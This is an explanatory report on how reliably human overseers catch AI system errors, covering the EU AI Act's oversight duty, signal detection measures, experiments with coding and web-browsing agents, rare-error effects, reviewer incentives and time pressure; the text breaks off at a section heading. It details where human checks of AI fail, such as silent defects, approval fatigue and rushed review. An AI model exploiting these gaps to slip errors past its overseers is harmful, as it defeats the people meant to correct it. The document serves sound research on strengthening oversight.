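# How reliable human oversight of AI systems is under stress and when failures are correlated

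## What is human oversight of an AI system, and what would make it reliable?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. In a hospital, an AI tool may search head CT scans for signs of bleeding while a radiologist checks what it marks. In a software company, an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out long tasks by itself) may edit the code while a developer approves the edits. The radiologist and the developer are overseers, people whose job is to watch an AI system or review its outputs, and who have the power to correct or stop it. They are often the last check before a mistake does harm, so it matters how often that check works and whether it still works under stress.

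*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law call for it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to choose these people, train them and give them the role, so a colleague who happens to glance at the screen does not count. This working definition came out of a seminar that computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers held at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in the summer of 2025.

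The definition also ties effectiveness to results, so oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), similarly asks for oversight to have a tangible, positive effect on outcomes rather than be a symbolic gesture.

Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of effective oversight, ranked by how much they demand of the overseer. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection requires the person to notice inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. Synergy, the most demanding level, requires the person and the system together to do better than either would alone. A safety plan that relies on a human check does not need synergy, but it does need error detection and usually handover as well.

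Oversight also happens at different speeds. A radiologist corrects a report for one patient in real time, developers look for gradual decline in the tool's performance over weeks, and compliance officers enforce rules and contracts. In a fast-moving incident, oversight depends mostly on the people working in real time.

### Approving, watching and answering

Real-time overseers do at least three jobs. One is to approve single actions before they take effect. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, by default asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how repeated approvals lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

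Another job is to watch a running system and interrupt it if necessary, without anyone prompting the overseer to look. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who supervises a fleet of autonomous vehicles. The work may be so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.

The overseer's remaining job is to respond to the system's requests for help. This saves them from having to search for problems, but only those that the system detects. A silent failure, which produces no error message or other visible sign, never generates a request.

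People move between these jobs as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and the company's agents. According to the summary in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, new users of Claude Code tend to approve each action and interrupt in roughly 5% of turns, while experienced users let the agent run and interrupt in roughly 9%. On the most complex work, the agent asks the user questions more than twice as often as the user interrupts it.

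These measurements count interruptions by people overseeing AI, which are not the same as caught failures. The higher figure might mean that experienced users notice more, or equally that there is more to interrupt when nobody vets each step beforehand.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents and found a wider range of oversight work. Besides monitoring agents in real time, the developers set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it, and reviewed the finished result. This final review is similar to approval but covers much more work at once. Some developers treated passing test results as a guarantee that the code was correct, so they relied mostly on the tests to detect errors. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large company as the researchers, and nearly all used agents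 several times a week, so the sample leans towards skilled and well-equipped overseers. The interviews describe how these developers oversee agents but don't measure what share of errors they catch.

### Four steps, each of which can fail

Whatever the job, four things must happen before an overseer prevents harm:

1. The failure reaches a person in time. The relevant scan, log entry or alert has to get to someone while there is still something to be done.
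2. The person notices it.
3. The person decides correctly. A developer may see an odd command and wrongly conclude that it is harmless.
4. The person can still act. They need the authority, the skill and a control that works.

The steps follow the preconditions that Gaube and colleagues set out. Monitoring requires that information is available and that the overseer detects and interprets it. Intervention requires that the overseer is capable of acting and that the action is feasible in the circumstances. Sterz and colleagues draw on philosophy to give a similar account, in which an effective overseer has causal power over the system, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk. The requirement of causal power rules out what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. Intentions matter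 because someone who sees the danger and could halt the system may still prefer not to hold up production.

Because every step has to succeed, the probabilities multiply:

P(harm prevented) = P(reaches a person in time) × P(notices) × P(decides correctly) × P(can act)

Each term after the first assumes that the earlier steps went well. If, for illustration, each step works 95% of the time, the whole chain works about 81% of the time, and at 90% per step it works about 66% of the time. A study that shows participants every case and gives them a working "reject" button ensures that the failure reaches them and that they can act on it. Its result therefore covers only noticing and deciding, and real oversight will do worse if alerts get lost or arrive late.

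### What EU law asks of oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret and override its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar control. For remote biometric identification, the article also requires a check by at least two people.

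Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough independent checking. Providers must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of this tendency. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier find that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. The requirement is also fairly modest, because an overseer can be aware of the bias and still have it. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of failures that an overseer must catch or a maximum number of alerts that one person may handle.

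The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets two starting dates. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of their link to the product laws in Annex I. The Annex III date is sixteen months later than the original date of 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). Systems already on the market before the new dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

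Some critics question such a mandate. Sterz and colleagues discuss Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms and argues that research has not shown that people can provide this kind of supervision. He thinks governments should see that evidence before they rely on human oversight. Organisations also often adopt an AI system to improve on human judgment, yet appoint the same humans to correct it. However, Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did catch the errors of automated systems, and they judge the overall evidence to be mixed. Resolving the question requires a way to measure how well overseers perform.

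### Misses, false alarms and the threshold for speaking up

The obvious measure of how reliable oversight is would be the detection rate, the share of an AI system's failures that the overseer notices. Failures the overseer does not notice are called misses, and correct outputs the overseer treats as failures are called false alarms. An overseer who rejected every output would have a perfect detection rate but be useless, so the detection rate has to be considered together with the false alarms.

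Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. The theory separates two factors that a detection rate combines. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the overseer can tell flawed outputs from sound ones. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before raising an alarm.

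Take three invented overseers who each review 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B | Overseer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs caught | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Flawed outputs missed | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Sound outputs wrongly flagged | 90 | 19 | 270 |
| Sound outputs passed | 810 | 881 | 630 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The bottom two rows use the standard formulas, which appear for instance in a neuroscience paper, *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*:

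d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. Overseer A catches 90% of the flawed outputs and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.6, and a c of 0. A positive c means the overseer is reluctant to raise an alarm.

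B and C have the same detection rate of 70%, but for different reasons. B can tell good from bad as well as A can but flags a case only when fairly sure, so an instruction to flag more of the doubtful cases would help. C is worse at telling good from bad, and the same instruction would mostly produce more false alarms on top of the 270. C needs better information, better training or more time.

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, show how much confusion this has caused in research on vigilance. Since the 1940s, laboratory studies have found that people who watch for rare events detect fewer of them as time passes. Many researchers interpreted this as a loss of sensitivity, but the detection rate also falls when people's criterion rises, meaning they become more reluctant to respond. Researchers can distinguish the two only by checking false alarms, which increase when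 sensitivity falls and decrease when the criterion rises. In many of these experiments, participants raised hardly any false alarms even at the start, which left no room for a decrease, so researchers could not tell which explanation was right. These experiments used simple perceptual tasks, not AI oversight, but any study of overseers that reports only detection rates will have the same problem.

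Oversight is harder when failures are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were flawed, overseer A, with the same skill and threshold, would catch 9 and raise 99 false alarms. More than nine in ten of A's alarms would be wrong, and A might understandably become more reluctant to raise them.

The method assumes that someone can establish afterwards which outputs were flawed. This is usually possible for a missed bleed on a scan, but less clear for an unfair decision. Langer and colleagues note that researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can count hits and misses.

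### Why an ordinary day does not settle it

Suppose an organisation assigns two overseers to every output, and each misses 10% of failures. The chance that both miss a given failure is 10% multiplied by the chance that the second overseer misses a failure the first has missed. If their errors are independent, both miss 1% of failures. If they miss exactly the same failures, both miss 10%, and the second overseer catches nothing extra. Real pairs probably fall somewhere in between. Error correlation, written as rho, measures how much two overseers tend to miss the same failures.

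Two people's errors can also coincide without either person influencing the other. Suppose they work independently and each misses 10% of failures on ordinary days, but on one day in twenty something goes wrong for both and each misses 60%. They then both miss the same failure 1% of the time on ordinary days and 36% of the time on bad days. Over the long run, if equally many failures occur every day, about two-thirds of their joint misses fall on the bad days. A test on an ordinary day would give the 1% figure, which is accurate only for ordinary days. Failures are also more frequent during an incident, so bad days account for an even larger share of joint misses than in this example.

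Overload can cause such a day. In a surge, requests for human attention arrive faster than the overseers can handle them. Some failures then wait in a queue until it is too late, however skilled the overseers are, as when nobody opens a scan in time.

Stress can change how an overseer responds to a failure, even when the failure reaches them and they have the authority to stop it. They may look at fewer things, settle on an explanation too early, or change how much evidence they want before they act. Testing rested people with time to spare does not show which of these effects stress will have, or how strong they will be.

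Overseers can make the same error even when they are not under stress. They may have had the same training, or each may be less careful because the other is there. Gaube and colleagues identified the second possibility as a risk in a hiring system with two designated overseers, but they did not measure it. The AI system can also cause the shared error. If it highlights the wrong region of a scan, two radiologists may both study that region and overlook a bleed a few centimetres away. A third radiologist with the same training and the same screen might well overlook it too.

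## How often does one person catch an AI system's mistake?

In experiments published in 2026, people who reviewed an AI system's work under ordinary conditions caught between about 40% and more than half of its mistakes. On individual tasks, the share ranged from 8% to 75%. Most of the reviewers were volunteers who had a few minutes for each item, and nothing serious depended on their answers.

### What recent experiments measured

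Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills each to build six small functions with a coding agent. The researchers decided in advance what code the agent would produce. Two of the six functions were correct, two had a silent defect that passed the automated checks, and two had a visible defect that failed the checks and came with a comment pointing to the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Anyone who tested it with a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance other than zero.

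Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results, or 39%. In four other cases they recognised the defect but failed to repair it, so the detection rate was about 45%. Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had fixed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't.

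Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they had to, because they couldn't hand over a function until it passed the checks. The paper gives catch rates and the corresponding confidence ratings only for silent defects. It also gives no count of how often participants wrongly suspected correct code, so readers can't calculate their sensitivity (d′) from these results.

That calculation is possible with data from a Microsoft Research paper, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Overseers checked an agent that browses the web to answer questions by reading its trace, a log of its steps with screenshots. In the last of the paper's three studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. They judged four with the standard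 trace and four with a new interface that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

The published accuracy figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. With the standard trace, they also rejected 2 of 24 correct answers. This gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a criterion of about 0.6, meaning they had some ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones but leaned towards accepting. The new interface mostly changed how sure they felt. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the standard trace. The size of that difference is very uncertain because there were only 12 participants.

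The most encouraging result comes from a study of default judgments, which a court can grant to a plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. The court should first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant that checks debt-collection cases against seven such requirements and cites the passages it relies on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Only some of the students had the assistant.

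The assistant was wrong on roughly 7% of the requirements, and the students who used it overruled most of its mistakes. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unaided students had judged correctly, but they were still 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the unaided students and about a quarter faster.

These students may have been unusually careful. Unaided, they rejected 8 of the 11 cases with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The real court rejected none of a sample of 92 requests, although Worledge and colleagues found such defects in 6 of them. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on a case and didn't work from the students' explicit checklist. The court's decisions involved no AI, so they show only how far ordinary paperwork review can fall short of review in a well-run experiment.

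*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 50 hours of real work by one scientist. The scientist directed a lead agent and several specialist agents, which ran an X-ray instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. An AI then audited the transcripts to trace who had introduced each error and who had caught it. In the three sessions, the scientist caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors.

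These percentages show how the scientist and the agents divided the work of catching errors. They are not true detection rates, because the audit could count only errors that somebody corrected, not those that nobody found. On the other hand, the agents corrected some errors that the scientist might have noticed a few minutes later. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how many errors the scientist could have caught alone.

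| | Overseers | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with Python skills | Two-thirds (half of these silently) | 39% of silent defects fixed |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 technology employees | Half | 54% |
| Worledge and colleagues | Law students | About 7% | More than half |
| Luthra and colleagues | One scientist | Unknown | 12–26% of specialist agents' corrected errors |

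An average of the last column would mean very little. Even within the coding study, where the agent and interface were the same, participants fixed the refund defect 75% of the time and another defect only 8% of the time. The harder defect merged two gym classes if one began exactly when the other ended, and only a test of that case would reveal it. A planner who assumed a typical rate of 50% would overestimate how often people fix that defect by a factor of about six.

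Programmers with more expertise also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An average over several studies would therefore depend mostly on which tasks the researchers chose and whom they recruited.

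### Looking in the wrong place

Most participants who missed a silent defect had made some effort to check. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond running the required checks, but in 23 tasks this extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 40 tasks they examined a risk that came from the task's requirements, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They misread that evidence five times. Far more attempts failed because people tested the wrong thing than because they misunderstood a revealing result.

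People can also miss a wrong answer because the agent's process looks orderly. In an earlier study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people three kinds of summary of an agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy. Each kind of summary was tested on different questions, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

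Looking at the results can reveal a mistake that checking the settings misses, as happened in the X-ray sessions. The scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was in place. But the scientist noticed on a plot that the measured positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was correct, but the code that should have applied it was faulty.

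Sometimes the overseer doesn't know the right answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with a small OpenAI model on questions that ranged from science to spotting deception. The model was wrong on about 31% of the questions. The model was wrong and the human answer was right on only 8.9% of all questions. People working without the model's help were therefore right in fewer than a third of the cases where it failed, and more attention would not have helped much with the rest.

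### Trusting the system, and losing the habit of checking

Automation bias adds to these problems, because the system's answer can replace a person's own judgment. For the questions on which a model was least confident, Xu and colleagues showed people its two most likely answers, each with an explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, which was not statistically significant. Showing the answers helped people adopt good suggestions much more than it helped them reject bad ones. This isn't a clean measure of automation bias, because the questions the model got wrong may also have been harder for people.

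The study of law students is a better test because researchers could compare the students with unaided reviewers of the same cases. The researchers found some automation bias on most requirements, but it affected few cases. One plausible reason is that students could check a claim by opening the one page of the file that the assistant cited, but participants in the web-browsing study often had to work through a long trace or repeat the search themselves.

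Trust also builds over time. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described checking an AI system's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job. The experiment hinted at the same pattern. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it may exaggerate how quickly alertness fades.

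In laboratory vigilance studies, people's detection rates fall over time. The same may happen to people overseeing AI, but the experiments on AI oversight are too short to show it. In the coding study, participants improved, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. The researchers had shown them their results between rounds, and one participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. Few overseers at work find out so quickly what they have missed.

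Records of real incidents can't show how often one person catches an AI system's mistake, because incident databases record the failures that caused harm or controversy and leave out most of those that an overseer stopped. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 reported failures between people and AI agents, and found some in which supervision had lapsed while the agent was still performing as expected.

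### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

In the coding study, two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were wrong, and in the web-browsing study, half of the answers were. An organisation would be unlikely to deploy a system with error rates that high, so errors are probably rarer in deployed systems. This matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect.

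The classic evidence comes from an experiment that did not involve AI. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools, a laboratory version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Fleck and Mitroff challenged this interpretation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They suspected that people who repeatedly answer "nothing there" start to press the key too soon and realise their mistake a moment later. When participants could correct their previous answer, the effect largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used harder searches, closer to real baggage screening, and found that people missed many rare targets even when they could correct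 themselves. Hasty key presses explain part of the effect in simple tasks, but not all of it.

Experts at work also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half of the images showed cancer, they missed 12%.

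Wolfe and colleagues concluded from further experiments in 2007 that people miss more targets when targets are rare mainly because they need stronger evidence before reporting one. If the same holds for people overseeing AI, a more reliable system would leave fewer mistakes to catch, but its overseer would catch a smaller share of them. If a system's error rate fell from 10% to 1% and the overseer's miss rate rose from 16% to 30%, as in the baggage experiment, the mistakes that got past both would still fall from 16 to 3 per 1,000 outputs. However, a safety plan based on the old miss rate would underestimate the remaining risk by nearly half.

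None of the four AI studies in the table varied the share of wrong outputs while keeping the task the same, so the size of the effect in AI oversight is unknown. The law students caught most of the assistant's mistakes at an error rate of about 7%, which suggests that people who can check each claim quickly can still catch moderately rare mistakes. This result is only weak evidence about how well people would catch the mistakes of a system that fails once in ten thousand outputs.

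### What it costs to keep someone looking

People also have less incentive to check for mistakes when mistakes are rare. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, built an economic model in which the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

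The argument starts with an employer who can't see how carefully a reviewer checks. Let p be the probability that the AI is wrong and e the reviewer's effort, from 0 to 1. The reviewer catches a mistake with probability q(e), and the effort costs them c(e) in time and tedium. If the employer pays R for each final output that is correct, the reviewer expects to gain

R × [1 − p × (1 − q(e))] − c(e)

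Effort makes a difference to the pay only when the AI is wrong. A self-interested reviewer therefore increases it until one more unit of effort costs as much as it earns:

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

q′ is the rate at which the chance of a catch rises with effort, and c′ is the rate at which the cost of effort rises with effort. If p falls to a tenth of its value, the employer must raise R tenfold to keep effort the same.

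Suppose a reviewer who puts in effort e catches a mistake with probability q(e) = e, and that this effort costs the reviewer c(e) = e²/2. If the AI is wrong with probability p and the employer pays R per correct output, the reviewer chooses e = R × p. To get the reviewer to catch half of the mistakes, the employer must pay 5 units per correct output if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 50 units at 1%, and 500 units at 0.1%. The effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 units in every case.

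More elaborate pay rules don't remove the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final outputs, it must grow without limit as the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero. The proof also covers random spot checks, because most of the items checked will be ones the AI got right anyway. However, the minimum pay they establish for the general case grows much more slowly. For a risk-neutral reviewer, it rises with the logarithm of 1/p, so it triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while simple pay per correct output rises a hundredfold.

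The result also depends on the assumption that pay can never be negative. If the reviewer instead earned a flat wage and paid a fine for each mistake they let through, an error rate of 0.1% would require a fine of 500 units in the example above. The reviewer would pay it on only one output in 2,000, an average of 0.25 units per output, and that average stays the same however rare the mistakes become. Few employers could lawfully impose such a fine, but a radiologist who misses a cancer may face a lawsuit or lose a job, which has a similar effect. The paradox should therefore be strongest for people who have little to lose from a miss, such as casual workers who label data.

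People also check for reasons other than money. The law students received a $100 gift card and a free dinner regardless of their accuracy, and they still overruled most of the assistant's mistakes. If they had been purely self-interested, they would have accepted every recommendation. But one four-hour session is weak evidence of how carefully someone will check after a year of nearly perfect outputs, and Wharton argues that professional norms alone will not sustain attention for that long.

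Other economists have reached similar conclusions from different models. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, found that an organisation that wants a person to make an effort may choose to invest less in the AI's reliability. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, found that AI raises the cost of sustaining high effort because it makes merely satisfactory work so easy. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because all of these models assume a self-interested worker who needs an incentive to make an effort. The results are also mathematical, and none of them measures how overseers behave.

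As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant AI mistakes in a small share of the tasks and pay a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. The reward for effort then depends on how many mistakes the employer plants, not on how many the AI makes. Under the same formulas, planting mistakes in 5% of tasks and paying a bonus of 10 units would lead the reviewer to catch half of all mistakes. The average bonus would be 0.25 units per task, whatever the AI's own error rate.

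Planting mistakes would also make mistakes more common, which might counteract the low-prevalence effect. In live work, if the reviewer missed a planted mistake, someone would have to remove it before it did harm. Planted mistakes must also resemble real ones, because a reviewer who learned to recognise them could collect every bonus and approve everything else unread. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past errors.

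## What do stress and time pressure do to detection?

When people are short of time, they often accept more of an AI system's wrong advice, especially if they see it before forming their own view. The evidence on acute stress and fatigue is weaker because most of it comes from tasks without AI. An emergency can combine time pressure, stress and fatigue, but each impairs people differently, so an experiment on one is little evidence about the others.

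### Deadlines, workload, acute stress and fatigue

People under a deadline gather less information, and they may settle on the first answer they see because considering others takes time. For example, a developer with one minute to approve a change may read the agent's summary and skip the code.

A person with a high workload has to divide their attention among several tasks, even if none of them has a deadline. Researchers have mostly linked automation bias to this kind of multitasking. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) notes that people also show the bias when they have only one task, perhaps because the system's output is hard to verify.

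Acute stress is a bodily and emotional response to threat that raises blood pressure and levels of the hormone cortisol. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) summarizes earlier research on "perceptual narrowing", in which people under stress take in less of the available information and hold less of it in mind. An overseer might stare at the loudest alarm and overlook a log entry beside it. Focusing on the alarm would help if it pointed to the real problem. Stress might also change the overseer's criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before acting. A frightened person might halt a system on slight evidence, or wait for proof because a wrong shutdown would have serious consequences.

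Fatigue builds up over hours of work or after lost sleep. Tired people have lapses in which they respond late or not at all. Extra time per decision would help someone under a deadline, but it may do little for someone who has stopped paying attention.

Experiments do not always separate time pressure from high workload. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. When the researchers changed only the time limit, from 25 seconds per decision to 12, people used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload.

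### What a countdown does to people who use AI advice

Swaroop and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments. They paid online participants to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of logical rules. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, and some saw a timer that counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle. They could continue after it reached zero, but the numbers turned red.

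| When participants saw the AI's advice | Flawed advice accepted, without → with timer | Accuracy score, without → with timer | Seconds per puzzle, without → with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 |
| Before answering | 41% → 59% | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 |
| After giving their own answer | 36% → 44% | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 |
| A random mix of the above | 50% → 44% | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 |

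The timer had its clearest effect on people who saw the advice before answering. They rejected 59% of the flawed recommendations without the timer and 41% with it. These figures only roughly measure detection, because half of the flawed recommendations were for a medicine that worked, and participants could reject bad advice without understanding what was wrong with it.

Their accuracy fell by only three percentage points, so an organisation that tracked accuracy alone would hardly have noticed the change. The participants had good reason to rely on the AI, because people working under the timer without advice scored 51%, well below the AI's 70%. But an overseer is there to catch the AI's errors, and someone who copies the AI catches none of them.

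Swaroop and colleagues report accuracy, response time and acceptance of flawed advice, but not how often people rejected good advice. The results therefore can't show whether the timer made people worse at telling good advice from bad or only more reluctant to overrule the AI.

The smaller experiment gave a less clear result. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. Those who saw the advice first accepted 51% of flawed recommendations without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. After working under the timer, people kept working quickly without it, which may have hidden part of its effect. Practice also makes people faster, so the experiment doesn't prove that rushed habits persist after an emergency, but a team that has just been through one may not return to careful checking immediately.

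### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Professionals also rely more on AI when they are rushed. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked without AI and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate beside each image. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

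The researchers measured reliance by how far each person moved towards the AI:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Here "first" is the person's estimate without the AI, "final" is their estimate with it, and "AI" is the AI's estimate. A score of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's. Someone who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 60% and answered 40% would score 0.5. The countdown raised the average reliance score from 0.48 to 0.54.

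Time pressure, imposed by a countdown, did not make people abandon correct judgments more often. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. A wrong AI estimate accompanied a switch from a correct to an incorrect answer in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. The answers in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread in both, that difference could be due to chance. Some of the switches may also be ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely give identical estimates two weeks apart.

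The extra reliance came with almost no drop in confidence. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which analyses assessments from the same kind of experiment, reports average confidence of 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. An overseer who relies more on the AI but feels about as confident would have little reason to ask for help.

Pathologists with more experience relied less on the AI. Each step up the study's four-level experience scale lowered reliance by 0.06, about as much as the countdown raised it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether experience weakens the countdown's effect, and only two participants had worked for less than five years.

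### Less time sometimes means less reliance

By contrast, *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) found that people were more likely to follow an AI's suggestion when they had more time for their final decision. Participants gave an initial answer before they saw the suggestion. The effect of having less time for the initial answer depended on the task.

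Anchoring may explain both patterns. People tend to start from the first answer available and adjust away from it with effort, and they stop adjusting sooner when time is short. In the alien puzzles, participants who saw the advice first started from the AI's answer, while Cao and colleagues' participants started from their own, so a deadline kept each group close to its starting point. Anchoring doesn't explain why the timer in the alien puzzles slightly increased acceptance of flawed advice even among people who had answered first. But the timer also rushed their first answer, so they may have trusted it less.

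If the explanation is right, overseers will probably detect errors poorly when they rush to approve an agent's finished work, because they see the agent's answer first and usually have no answer of their own.

Whether time pressure hurts the final result also depends on how reliable the system is. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, participants searched for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. They depended more on the aid under time pressure, which improved the joint result when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not.

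Tatasciore and Loft found that giving some participants more information about the reasons for the automated advice improved their accuracy but did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline. A safety plan therefore can't assume that a clearer display will make up for too little time to read it.

*Offloading Score* (2026) takes it as established that tighter deadlines make people rely more on AI. It introduces a measure of how much people rely on AI when they build web applications, and tests it on 20 people with one hour and 20 people with four. It treats a higher score in the one-hour group as evidence that the measure works. The result supports the measure only if deadlines do increase reliance, so it isn't independent evidence that they do.

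A longer deadline does not guarantee more checking either, because the overseer still has to want to check. The University of Chicago describes an experiment on critical thinking in which people who had AI from the start went back to the source documents less often while writing, and did not seem to deliberate more even when they had enough time.

### Acute stress without a clock

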